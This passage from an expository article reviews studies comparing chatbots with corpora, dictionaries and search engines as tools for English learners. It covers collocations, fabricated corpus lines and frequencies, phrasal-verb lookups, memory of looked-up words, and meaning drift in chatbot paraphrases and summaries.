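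The instruction had asked ChatGPT for "academic text", so some formality was to be expected, and the model is now several generations old. The essays also came from learners, not native speakers, so they can't show how close either the learners or ChatGPT came to ordinary usage. Zhang and Crosthwaite warn that a chatbot's collocations come from a statistical process that nobody can inspect and may not match what people write in a given setting, a concern that also applies to newer models. A learner who wants examples for an informal email should therefore tell the chatbot so, and might check one or two phrases with a quoted search.

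### Quotations, corpus lines and frequencies that a chatbot makes up

A chatbot can mislead a learner by presenting its own sentences as quotations. If the learner asks for five lines from COCA that contain *depend on*, with the source of each, a chatbot without access to the corpus can still generate five lines in the right layout, with magazine titles and years. It can do this because its training text contains many concordances and references to imitate. Even if the English is excellent, any lines that nobody wrote are hallucinations and give the learner no new evidence about usage.

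A made-up frequency is harder to notice because a figure like "about 48 times per million words" looks like the result of a search, even if the chatbot never ran one. A model can usually identify *depend on* as more common than *depend of*, but it doesn't keep a count of either phrase. The exact figure for a phrase in a particular corpus is as arbitrary as the birthdays in the argument by Kalai and colleagues.

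The most extensive comparison of chatbots with corpora comes from Mark Davies, the linguist who created COCA. In 2025 he published seven papers with more than 100 tests of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024. In *AI/LLM integration with the corpora from English-Corpora.org*, he concludes from these tests that the words and phrases the models generated did not match the corpus data very well, but that the models were quite good at analysing data.

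Davies found that the models were better at judging how frequent phrases are than at listing frequent words and phrases. When he asked for frequent words that fit a pattern, such as words beginning with *spri-* or ending in *-break*, 30–50% of the words they listed were not among the frequent ones in the corpus. They also had trouble listing common phrases, especially ones built around words with little meaning of their own, such as *he* and *his*. But when he gave them a set of phrases to rank by frequency, they usually did well, and even ranked phrases from the corpus above phrases they had suggested themselves.

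This is probably because a model listing the most common nouns after *dark* has to choose from thousands of possible nouns, and it tends towards ones that seem typical or vivid. To rank *dark hair* and *dark matter*, it only has to compare two familiar phrases. For a learner, "Is it more usual to write *depend of* or *depend on*?" is therefore a safer question than "What are the ten most common words after *depend*?", and either is safer than asking for a number. Davies found that the models were best at comparing the meaning and use of two words through the words that occur near them, which is useful for pairs like *depend on* and *rely on*.

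A chatbot may analyse corpus lines badly even when the lines are real. *Concordance analysis is still something that humans do best* (2024), a page from the University of Erlangen–Nuremberg (FAU), describes a test in which ChatGPT had to find links between Islam and homosexuality in a set of lines. It picked out seven lines, none of which the human analysts had chosen. One was about wine and the length of homosexual men's index fingers, and had no evident connection with Islam. ChatGPT then sorted the seven lines into five categories, one of them based on a single line. In other tests from the same period, ChatGPT sometimes altered the lines it was given. This is worse for a language learner, because a line with a changed preposition is no longer evidence of how that preposition is used.

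All these results come from models that OpenAI and Google have since replaced several times. Newer models probably choose better candidates and misread fewer lines, but however good their English is, a sentence they compose is still not an example of somebody else's writing.

### Can a chatbot replace a corpus?

Convenience is the best argument for the chatbot. Corpus searches take training, and the lines of results can overwhelm weaker students. Han and Shin cite a study that excluded lower-level learners because its researchers considered corpus work too hard for them. In Han and Shin's own workshop, some students still preferred a bilingual dictionary to Google for finding new words. Learners get no evidence from a tool they don't use, whereas a beginner can ask a chatbot about *depend* in their own language and get a usable answer.

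In *Why not just use AI instead of corpora?*, Davies (2026) considers tasks such as finding the nouns that most often follow *dark*, or words that are more common in fiction than in academic writing. He grants that asking a chatbot would be much easier than learning to use a corpus, but thinks it is a mistake to rely on language models alone for frequency data. He has instead added them to his corpora, so that the corpus supplies the words and the model helps to interpret them. Davies runs these corpora, so he has an interest in the outcome, though he also credits the models with a good deal in his tests.

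A chatbot is good enough for checking whether *depend of* is standard English, because the phrase is a well-known error and the models are good at such comparisons. But a chatbot's unsupported answer isn't enough for a student who wants to know whether chemists write *dependence on* or *dependence upon* more often, or for a teacher preparing a handout with genuine examples. They need sentences they can trace and counts that others can repeat.

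### What changes when a chatbot can search the web

A chatbot with web search can find a dictionary entry for *depend*, copy an example from it and add a link. This largely solves the problem of sources if the learner opens the link and finds the sentence there. But the chatbot may shorten or tidy up a quotation, or link to a page that discusses the phrase without containing the example.

Web search is less useful for checking how common a phrase is. It returns a few pages that seem relevant to the question, and for "depend of" these are likely to be pages about the mistake. Such a small, unrepresentative sample of English can't show how often people use the phrase. A chatbot with access to a corpus could search it, but its answer should name the corpus and the query so that the learner can run the same search.

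Learners can check a suspicious quotation the same way they would check *depend of*, by searching for six or seven distinctive words from it in quotation marks. If the search finds the sentence, they can see who wrote it and when. If it finds nothing, the sentence may still be real, because search engines don't index every page and pages change after the engine has visited them. In that case it is best to treat the sentence as an example the chatbot composed, which may be fine to learn from but not to quote.

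## Which tool helps more with unfamiliar words?

Learners need help with words in both reception and production, and a tool that handles one well may be poor at the other. In reception, they meet a word they don't know, such as *torrid* in "They face a torrid time in tonight's game", and need its meaning. In production, they know what they want to say but not how to say it in English. For example, someone complaining about a man who pushed in ahead of everyone at the bus stop might need the phrase *jump the queue*.

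Most researchers who have studied these tasks compared chatbots with online dictionaries rather than search engines. Their results are still relevant to search engines, because a search for "torrid meaning" usually leads to a dictionary entry, either on a publisher's site or in Google's dictionary box.

### What a dictionary leaves to the learner

Dictionaries list information by word, so a reader can easily find *torrid*, but then has to choose between several meanings: very hot, passionate, or full of difficulties. In a sentence about a team before a hard game, only the last meaning fits.

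In *Contrasting a new AI-powered dictionary designed for on-screen reading with electronic dictionaries*, Frankenberg-Garcia (2025) examined how easily a reader could find the right meanings of 39 words and phrases from an online article about screen time. Merriam-Webster had the relevant meaning for 33 of them, the *Oxford Dictionary of English* for 36, and Reverso, a new dictionary created with language models, for 37.

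The right meaning usually came first or second in the entry, but *at first glance* came 11th under *glance* in the Oxford dictionary and 20th in Merriam-Webster. The Oxford dictionary defined *meditation* as "the action or practice of meditating", which doesn't help someone who doesn't know the verb. No learners took part, so the comparison shows how far someone may have to search an entry, but not how often people give up or choose the wrong meaning.

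Writers have a harder problem, because even a rich dictionary entry can't help them if they don't know which word to look up (Lew, Ptasznik and Wolfer, 2024, *The effectiveness of ChatGPT as a lexical tool for English*). A *monolingual* dictionary, which defines English words in English, has no entry for a description such as "pushing in at a bus stop". A *bilingual* dictionary partly solves this because writers can start from a word in their own language, but they may still have to choose among several translations.

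A learner can paste the sentence into a chatbot and ask what *torrid* means there, or describe the man at the bus stop in any language and ask for the English phrase. Once the learner has a phrase, they can check it in a dictionary.

### Forty phrasal verbs and three tools

To measure how much these differences matter, Lew and colleagues randomly assigned 166 Polish university students of English to use ChatGPT-3.5, the Polish–English dictionary Diki, or the monolingual *Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English*. The test covered 40 uncommon *phrasal verbs*, which combine a verb with a small word such as *off* or *up* and are often hard to understand from their parts.

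For the production task, the students translated 20 Polish sentences into English. The test paper gave them the verb but not the small word that goes with it. For example, one sentence meant "She suddenly stopped speaking during her speech". If the verb supplied was, say, *break*, the student had to write *broke off*. For the reception task, the students read 20 English sentences with other phrasal verbs and translated the underlined parts into Polish.

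The researchers also scored whether each English translation conveyed the meaning, even without the phrasal verb. "She suddenly stopped talking" would pass, for example.

| Tool | Produced the phrasal verb | Conveyed the meaning | Understood the phrasal verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 84% | 97% | 71% |
| Diki (bilingual) | 67% | 81% | 85% |
| Longman (monolingual) | 40% | 69% | 67% |

How the tools work explains the production scores. Students with Longman could look up *break*, but then had to read through its many phrasal verbs to find an English definition that matched the Polish sentence. Students with Diki could search for a Polish word, but the translation might not use the required English verb. Students with ChatGPT could give it both the whole sentence and the required verb. The choice of tool mattered more than two extra years of study, since third-year students with Longman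 did considerably worse than first-year students with ChatGPT.

The researchers told the ChatGPT group to use whatever approach seemed likely to produce correct answers, so a student could have asked for a translation and copied it. As in the Dhaka study, the score may partly measure the chatbot's English.

#### Who marked the translations

The percentages for meaning in the middle column of the table come from GPT-4, which graded the translations. Two of the researchers then graded a sample of 164 different answers without seeing GPT-4's grades. They accepted 82 and 91 of them, while GPT-4 accepted 104, so the percentages are probably too high. GPT-4 could also have favoured sentences written by another OpenAI model, but the scores for phrasal verbs, which came from a program that looked for the expected forms, put the tools in the same order.

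It is also unclear which devices the Longman group used. Lew and colleagues say in one passage that the group used their own phones, and in another that everyone used university computers. Long entries are harder to read on a phone, so using phones could have lowered the Longman group's scores a little, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 44 points.

### Why the bilingual dictionary did better for reading

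The reception task required answers in Polish. Diki's entries give Polish translations, whereas ChatGPT had to generate them. Its Polish was weaker than its English because its training text was mostly English. Lew and colleagues found quite a few mistranslations in the ChatGPT group's answers. When they tested ChatGPT themselves on the same phrasal verbs, it made similar mistakes, even with GPT-4.

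Diki's 14-point lead over ChatGPT is uncertain because a handful of phrasal verbs account for much of it. ChatGPT users were almost always right about eight of the 20 verbs, but their scores on the other 12 varied widely and some were very low. Diki users did badly on only two. Another set of 20 might produce a different result. In the researchers' statistical model, which allows for some phrasal verbs being harder than others, the estimated success rate on a typical one was 91% with Diki and 85% with ChatGPT, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

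Uneven quality may matter more to a learner than average quality, because a chatbot that explains most phrasal verbs perfectly and a few badly gives no sign of which are the bad ones. The learner can check an explanation by substituting it for the unfamiliar word in the sentence. This won't catch a wrong meaning that happens to fit, but if "They face a passionate time in tonight's game" sounds odd, the learner has reason to ask again or open a dictionary.

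#### Other comparisons

*A Comparative Study on the Effectiveness of AI Chatbots and Dictionary Apps* (Chen, 2025) summarises an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, which compared ChatGPT with Longman on rare nouns such as *sycophant* and *boondoggle*. The experiment involved 223 students. ChatGPT users scored 81% on production and 87% on reception, while Longman users scored 53% and 73%. ChatGPT's lead in reception was 14 points with these nouns, compared with only four with phrasal verbs. A likely reason is that *sycophant* has a single main meaning, while many phrasal verbs have several and the reader needs the one that fits the sentence. This is only a guess, because the students and scoring also differed.

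*Examining English-Majored Students' Performance and Attitudes towards ChatGPT and an Online Dictionary* (Mai and Tran, 2024) seems at first to confirm that dictionaries are better for reading. Mai and Tran divided 60 Vietnamese students between ChatGPT and the monolingual *Oxford Learner's Dictionaries*. The dictionary group scored higher on understanding words (reception), and the ChatGPT group scored higher on using them (production). To show that they understood a word, students chose the closest of four English options, so weak translation into Vietnamese can't easily explain the result.

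But the ChatGPT group improved more than the dictionary group on both tasks, compared with an earlier test that everyone took without help. It still scored lower on reception, so it must have started even further behind. The dictionary group's higher reception score may therefore reflect the students' existing vocabulary rather than the tool.

A third experiment, by Rees and Lew, tested definitions on their own. According to Chen, 43 students did a reading task with definitions from a Macmillan dictionary, chatbot-generated definitions, or no definitions. The two sets of definitions did not differ significantly in their effect, but with about 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Frankenberg-Garcia notes that the researchers generated the chatbot's definitions with a plain request to explain the word. The experiment therefore did not test a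 chatbot's main advantage for a reader, its ability to take the sentence into account.

### Which words do learners remember?

In *The Role of Chatbots, Google and Online Dictionaries in Meaning Comprehension*, Anna Dziemianko tested how well learners understood and remembered words they had looked up. In an online experiment, 128 upper-intermediate learners explained 25 English words with the help of five tools: ChatGPT-3.5, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, Google's English dictionary, Longman and COBUILD. They took a test on the meanings immediately afterwards and another after a delay.

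ChatGPT-3.5 and COBUILD produced the best results for understanding the words and remembering them immediately, followed by Copilot. Google's dictionary and Longman produced the worst. On the delayed test, however, learners remembered most after using COBUILD or Longman, and Google's dictionary did as well as Longman. Learners forgot meanings sooner when a chatbot had explained them.

"Google" in this experiment means Google's dictionary, which defines a single word. The result doesn't show how well learners remember a word after searching the open web and comparing several pages.

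COBUILD and Longman are both monolingual learners' dictionaries, yet they ranked at opposite ends in the first two tests, so the results also don't divide neatly between chatbots and dictionaries. A chatbot can explain a word through its typical use, as COBUILD does with *brink*. That might be why ChatGPT and COBUILD did similarly well at first, but it can't be why learners remembered COBUILD's explanations longer.

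The most puzzling result is that Longman users understood the words less well than ChatGPT users but did better on the delayed test. Effort is one possible reason, since Lew and colleagues observe that focused effort seems to help people remember words, and that asking a chatbot may take less of it than using a dictionary. They also suggest that chatbots might help people learn because using one is more social, closer to talking with a person. Dziemianko's delayed test fits the effort explanation better, though it did not isolate either factor.

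### A week later in China

Chen's experiment had a different result. Half of the 66 participants, all third-year English students at a Chinese university, used Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, and the other half used a bilingual dictionary app. They explained ten words in sentences, including *torrid*, and supplied the missing verb in ten collocations, such as "pick a fight". They did this first without help, then with their tool, and a week later in a surprise test without it. The scores are out of 10.

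| Task | Kimi | Dictionary app |
|---|---|---|
| Word meanings, with the tool | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Collocations, with the tool | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| Word meanings, one week later | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Collocations, one week later | 6.2 | 3.6 |

Kimi's lead in word meanings was statistically significant but tiny, and it came largely from dictionary users choosing the wrong meaning or misreading the definition. Three students with the dictionary took *torrid* to mean "passionate", although the correct meaning was in the same entry. Four misunderstood *stint*, which means a period of work.

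#### Mistakes with the right answer available

The collocations caused more trouble with both tools. Eight dictionary users wrote "teethe another tooth" instead of "cut another tooth". The app contained the correct phrase, but in a separate bank of example sentences that some students struggled to find. Another eight wrote "invoice a cheque", and would have found "write a cheque" if they had looked up "cheque".

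Kimi users made mistakes for other reasons. Nine wrote "cut the queue", apparently merging *cut in line* and *jump the queue*, both of which Kimi had offered with explanations and examples. Eleven wrote "quit a habit" where the answer was *break* or *kick*. They probably didn't ask Kimi because they felt sure of the verb, just as a learner who trusts "discuss about" has no reason to check it. "Quit a habit" is a minor mistake, and a more generous marker might have accepted it.

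Chen's figures for the collocations are slightly inconsistent. The scores for the ten individual phrases add up to about 8.8 with Kimi and 8.6 with the dictionary, but Chen reports 8.7 and 7.9. The two tools may therefore have been almost equally good while students were using them. The difference a week later is more reliable, because the individual scores still add up to about 6.0 with Kimi and 3.8 with the dictionary.

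Dictionary users' failure to find some phrases also can't fully explain the later difference. They all got *lift a ban* right with the app, but only 28% remembered it a week later. Among Kimi users, 94% got it right and 70% remembered it. For *say a prayer*, the share of correct answers fell from 97% to 33% in the dictionary group and from 82% to 70% in the Kimi group.

Chen attributes the better memory to Kimi's interactivity, which may have made the task easier and more engaging. Kimi's explanations and examples may also have helped by giving students more to read about each phrase. The test scores can't distinguish between these possible causes.

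In the questionnaires, a third of Kimi users said they were unsure how to word their questions. Students also pointed out that a dictionary entry puts the information about a word in one place, often with recorded pronunciation and pictures, whereas a chatbot user has to know what to ask for. Two-thirds of the dictionary users reported difficulties, such as finding English equivalents for particular Chinese phrases.

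### Why the two memory studies disagree

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Dziemianko found that learners remembered meanings better with the dictionaries, while Chen found no difference for meanings. Kimi's large advantage was in producing collocations, which Dziemianko did not test.

Chen's result is also too imprecise to rule out an advantage for dictionaries. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in remembered meanings runs from about one point (one word in ten) in the dictionary's favour to about one point in Kimi's.

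The kind of dictionary may explain some of the disagreement. Dziemianko's learners used dictionaries that explain English in English, so they had to work out each meaning. Chen's students could read a Chinese translation, which probably took no more effort than reading a chatbot's answer. If effort helps memory, a monolingual dictionary should beat a chatbot on the delayed test and a bilingual one should roughly tie with it, which is what happened. But Chen also cites a study by Lew and Doroszewska, which found that having translations in the learner's own language strongly predicted how well people remembered words. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that more effort always helps.

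The design of Chen's test may also have hidden a difference. Students saw the same sentences before using the tool, while using it and a week later, so the sentences could have reminded them of the meanings. "He scrawled his name at the bottom" makes *scrawled* fairly easy to guess, and more than 90% of students in each group remembered it. Only 55% of Kimi users and 61% of dictionary users remembered *banter*, whose sentence offered fewer clues.

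Poor explanations are a less likely cause of the forgetting in Dziemianko's study, because ChatGPT-3.5 was among the best tools for understanding the same words. Differences between Chen's students are harder to rule out. Chen describes random assignment but also calls the groups classes. If whole classes were assigned to each tool, the Kimi class may have been better at learning phrases to begin with. The first test couldn't show this, because almost nobody in either group knew the answers. The groups' experience also differed, since none of the dictionary users had used that app before, while most of the Kimi group regularly used other chatbots for English.

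*Integrating ChatGPT for vocabulary learning and retention* offers some support for Chen's pattern. It randomly assigned 71 learners of English in Saudi Arabia to practise with ChatGPT or attend lectures. The ChatGPT group did significantly better at producing vocabulary, but not at understanding it. However, these learners did exercises and received feedback, so the benefit may come from practising the words, and asking a chatbot for a word once might not have the same effect.

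A learner who wants to remember a word's meaning therefore has some reason to try a monolingual dictionary first, if its definitions are easy enough to understand. For collocations, the chatbot did better in the only direct comparison.

### What newer models are likely to change

OpenAI has long since replaced ChatGPT-3.5. Lew and colleagues collected their data between January and April 2024, and Dziemianko had presented her comparison, *An Insight into the Role of Chatbots, Google and Online Dictionaries*, by October that year. No published experiment appears to have repeated either study with learners and a 2026 model.

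The bilingual dictionary's lead in reading is the result most likely to have changed, because it seems to have depended on the chatbot's poor translations into Polish. Burkert and colleagues measured progress in translation, so a newer model would probably mistranslate fewer phrasal verbs. Lew and colleagues expect dictionaries to remain useful for longer in languages with little text online. The memory results could change less, since they depend partly on how much attention a learner gives a ready-made answer.

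Zheng and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI as a Bilingual Dictionary*, tested newer models without involving learners. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek v3.1 to define 100 English idioms in English and Chinese and to give example sentences. They checked all 200 entries and found no invented content. They suggest that common idioms appear so often in training text that a model is unlikely to invent content about them, so the result may not hold for rare ones.

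An entry can still mislead even if nothing in it is invented. Gemini and DeepSeek both defined *broad in the beam* as having wide hips, but Gemini's example described an old ship and DeepSeek's a horse. Zheng and Chen found that 10 of 13 examples in a corpus of news texts described people. They think the models avoided examples about people because the phrase can be offensive, and they consider this an advantage.

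It is also a drawback for a learner. Gemini's example doesn't illustrate the meaning in its own definition, because a ship can be literally broad in the beam, *beam* being the word for its width. Gemini also gave no label, whereas DeepSeek at least labelled the phrase colloquial. Someone who relied on Gemini's entry would understand the phrase in a novel, but might not realise it could insult a colleague. A learner who intends to use a new phrase should also ask who says it, about whom, and whether it could cause offence.

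## Can a learner rely on a chatbot to paraphrase and summarise?

A search engine can find a university's advice on paraphrasing and summarising, or a summary of a well-known novel, but a list of links can't paraphrase or summarise a learner's own paragraph or an article from class. The learner has to do that alone, or paste the text into a chatbot and then decide how far to trust the new version.

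### What a good paraphrase has to keep

A paraphrase expresses the same meaning in different words. Students need one when they report a source without quoting it, or when they restate an exam question at the start of an essay. A good paraphrase changes the vocabulary and sentence structure, and suits the register of the text around it. It also has to keep the meaning, including how many people or things the sentence is about, how sure the writer is, and whether one thing caused another.

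Suppose a student wants to use this sentence from a report:

> About a third of the 200 students in our survey slept badly, and they tended to get lower marks, perhaps because they were tired in class.

A faithful paraphrase might be:

> Roughly one in three of the 200 students surveyed slept poorly. Their marks were generally lower, possibly because they were tired during lessons.

Here is a version whose meaning has drifted:

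> Most students today sleep poorly, which leaves them tired in class and lowers their marks.

| Original | Drifted version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| about a third of the 200 students in our survey | most students today | The quantity, and the group it describes |
| tended to get lower marks | lowers their marks | A pattern became an effect of poor sleep |
| perhaps because | (nothing) | The hedge, or expression of doubt, disappeared |

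The version that drifts from the original meaning is shorter and smoother than the faithful one, and it is correct English, so a learner who checks only the grammar will find nothing wrong with it. A better check is to underline every number, hedge and expression of cause in the original, then look for each one in the paraphrase.

### How often paraphrases change the meaning

Hedges are easy to lose. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often language models change the certainty of a sentence when they rewrite it. They define the change as

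δ = c(new version) − c(original)

where c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. If δ is positive, the new version sounds more certain. In practice, they had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two versions on a five-point scale without being told which was the original. It compared each pair twice, in opposite orders. The table shows how often the certainty changed in either direction.

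| Model | Scientific finding, paraphrased | Scientific finding, rewritten as news | Medical sentence, paraphrased | Medical sentence, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

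On the scientific texts, three of the five models made claims sound more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain, while the other two did both about equally often. In one example, a report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for something on a chest X-ray, and Qwen3's paraphrase presented it as the actual explanation.

Many of the changes were probably slight. The 129 people who judged a sample of the pairs for Belem and colleagues often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts were closer to the group's average than a typical person's, so it was a reasonable judge.

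Other tests of meaning have had better results. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers checked 282 claims that models had rewritten. They agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon, although they disagreed about which claims had changed. The models were told to preserve the meaning, and the researchers were not checking specifically for changes in certainty. A reader could easily accept a paraphrase as equivalent overall and miss that *may* has become *is*.

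Most of the models in the table are small. Belem and colleagues also tried larger versions on two of the tasks, with mixed results. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the news rewrites, compared with 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.4-nano. A learner can't assume that paying for a stronger model will solve the problem.

Instructions helped somewhat. When the researchers told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with a change fell from 51% to 40% across the five models. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, which removes the overall bias but doesn't help a student whose sentence has changed.

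Repeated paraphrasing can make more sentences sound more certain than they did in the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of medical sentences after one round and 40% after five. With the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. A learner who dislikes the first version should still ask for another paraphrase of the original, not a paraphrase of the chatbot's version.

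#### When the student's own argument changes

Scientists and radiologists wrote the sentences in those tests. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) instead used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students, not specifically L2 learners, had written and revised in 2021, before ChatGPT. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model the first drafts and the expert feedback the students had received. In an automatic comparison, the models' revisions were further in meaning from the drafts than the students' own revisions were.

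One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. When asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, without the *perhaps*. The edit reversed the student's reason, so the argument contradicted itself.

This was revision rather than paraphrasing, and the expert's feedback may have required some changes of content, but it is very unlikely to have required that one. Each half of the new sentence makes sense by itself, which is why a learner should compare the whole argument with the original.

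### What happens to the learner's voice

A paraphrase can keep a learner's opinion and still not sound like the learner. In *The Cost of Perfect English*, Liu and Zhu (2026) had four models polish 106 argumentative essays by upper-intermediate (B2) university students from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The researchers then counted some of the words and structures that writers use to address readers or show their attitude.

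| Uses per 1,000 words | Students | After polishing, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns that involve the reader (*we*, *you*, *our*) | 17.2 | 1.9–4.6 |
| Rhetorical questions | 1.1 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Hedges (*may*, *perhaps*) | 8.0 | 4.0–8.7 |
| Boosters (*must*, *undoubtedly*) | 9.3 | 4.9–8.6 |

All four models removed most of the pronouns, but Gemini 1.5 also halved the number of hedges, while DeepSeek V3.2 added a few. One student opened an essay by asking whether restaurants should ban smoking and later wrote "I hate them who smoke at the restaurant". GPT-4o replaced the question with a statement that the issue had "sparked considerable debate", and the later sentence with a statement that second-hand smoke is "universally acknowledged as a severe health hazard".

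Liu and Zhu conclude that the models kept the core meaning while erasing the writer's identity. Their example casts some doubt on whether the meaning was kept, because the student had said that smoking harms everyone but not that everyone agrees. The loss of identity depends partly on the prompt, which asked for "elite American/British academic discourse". An editor with the same instructions would also have cut "I hate them". The study didn't include a neutral prompt for comparison, so it can't show how much of the change would result from a learner's simple request to paraphrase.

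The researchers also take the smaller differences between the polished essays as evidence that the models made the students sound alike. For pronouns, the differences are smaller partly because essays with almost no *we* or *you* can't differ much in how often they use them. But other research also suggests that models make writers sound more alike. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that after models had rewritten academic abstracts, software was worse at identifying the author's first language and classified more of the texts as American English.

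Whether this matters depends on the text. A student writing a lab report may be glad to lose the rhetorical questions, but a personal statement needs to sound like a person wrote it. The learner can ask the chatbot to keep the questions, the first person and any strong opinions, as Liu and Zhu recommend, and then check that it kept them.

### Learning to paraphrase, or having it done

Paraphrasing is also a way to study. To put a difficult sentence into other words, readers have to work out who did what, find another way to say it and notice what they don't understand. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, class paraphrasing as an active reading strategy that can help readers connect new information with what they already know. If a chatbot does the paraphrasing, the learner gets a second text to read but doesn't do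 that work.

Learners who find paraphrasing hard often copy a sentence and replace a few words, which teachers call *patchwriting*. Changing "slept badly" to "slept poorly" and "marks" to "grades" in the survey sentence would leave its structure intact, and many universities would treat the result as plagiarism. A chatbot usually changes the structure too, so its version looks less like copying. But the student hasn't written it, and the idea still needs a citation. A student who lightly edits the chatbot's paraphrase is also patchwriting.

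#### A class that compared its own writing with ChatGPT's

A chatbot's paraphrase may teach more if the learner writes first and then studies the differences. Bacon and Kraus (2025), in *Improving Academic Writing Proficiency for EFL Students*, tried this at a university in Thailand with 92 students, most of them from China, who had reached at least an elementary level of English (A2). All three classes had the same weekly lesson and wrote a paragraph or short essay on paper. Then they did different things:

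- One class practised general English with an app.
- Another analysed printed sample essays for the IELTS exam, with a list of questions.
- The third pasted its own writing into ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and asked for a paraphrase. A worksheet had students list the words that ChatGPT had used and they had not, and decide whether each was a good choice.

Two days after the course, the students each wrote a test essay. Three assessors marked the essays without knowing who wrote them or which class each writer was in. The ChatGPT class averaged 94%, and the other two classes 74% each.

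Bacon and Kraus report an improvement of 2.56 standard deviations for the ChatGPT class, which is hard to believe. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student at the end of the course would have outscored more than 99% of the same class at the start. The other classes improved by only 0.15 and 0.12, which is very little for fifteen weeks of writing lessons.

The result can't be attributed entirely to the tool. Only one class used each method, so any other difference between the classes could have affected the result. The ChatGPT class also started with much lower scores than the others, and many of its students had hardly written essays before, so they may have improved quickly from learning a standard essay plan. Bacon and Kraus adjusted the scores for the different starting points, but that can't correct for other differences between the classes. They also don't say whether students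 could use ChatGPT during the test.

Even if the gain is real, it may come from the comparison rather than the chatbot. Only the third class compared its own sentences with better versions of them, and a teacher's rewrites might have worked just as well. But a teacher with thirty students rarely has time to write them, so the chatbot makes the exercise practical.

Several students found ChatGPT's sentences too advanced or too formal. Some translated them on their phones, and others simplified them before using them. A learner could avoid some of this work by asking for a paraphrase at a particular level.

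Massoud and Zhang (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of ChatGPT on ESL Students' Perceptions of Writing Skills*, asked 19 lower-intermediate students in Japan how their confidence had changed over a six-week writing course with ChatGPT. Massoud and Zhang emphasise gains in confidence in organising paragraphs and citing sources, not in paraphrasing. The students rated their earlier confidence from memory at the end of the course, and nobody tested whether their paraphrasing had improved.

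For paraphrasing, a chatbot is a good source of alternative wordings if the learner understands the original well enough to check them. Learners are most tempted to use one when they don't fully understand a sentence, which is also when it is risky. To get better at paraphrasing, the learner should write a version first and look at the chatbot's afterwards.

### What a summary can get wrong

A summary has to leave things out, so an omission is a mistake only if readers would draw a different conclusion from the full text. A summary can also *overgeneralise*, by making a claim broader than it is in the original, or add something the original doesn't contain.

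A chatbot can omit details, overgeneralise and add a claim in a single sentence. The conclusion of a medical trial was that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" among young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group. The summary omits the 26-week period, the two weekly doses and the lack of effect on body mass index, all of which were in the trial report. It presents one trial's result as a general truth about the drug, and it adds *safe*, which was not part of the trial's conclusion.

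#### Summaries that claim too much

The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, who compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of these things:

- It described a whole category without saying how many, as in "parental warmth is protective".
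- It reported a result in the present tense, as if it held everywhere and not only for the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 already contained such a conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, first after a simple request and then after a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
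|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may overgeneralise because they overrate the credibility of broad claims. That would explain the general tendency but not the effect of the prompt.

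Specialists' summaries of 100 medical articles, written for a journal service, were no more likely than the articles themselves to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of such conclusions appearing in the chatbots' summaries of the same articles were nearly five times as high as in the specialists' summaries.

Counting a change of tense as an error is a strict standard. "Bariatric surgery is associated with a lower incidence of cancer" may be true even if the researchers wrote *was*, and science teachers routinely use the present tense for established facts. But the researchers may have chosen the past tense because they had studied only one group of patients. An L2 learner who uses chatbot summaries as a model for reporting research could get into the habit of writing *is* and *reduces* where careful writers put *was* and *may reduce*.

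#### Newer models against human writers

Developers have since replaced all the models in that study. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The material included Chinese fiction, English news, recorded academic talks and European Union law in 24 languages. For each text, three people ranked five model summaries and one human summary without knowing which was which.

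Human summaries ranked higher than the models' summaries in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the material. On a scale from 1 to 5, they scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for coverage of important information and faithfulness to the source. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human writers for coherence, so a reader who judges a summary by how well it reads could choose the less faithful one.

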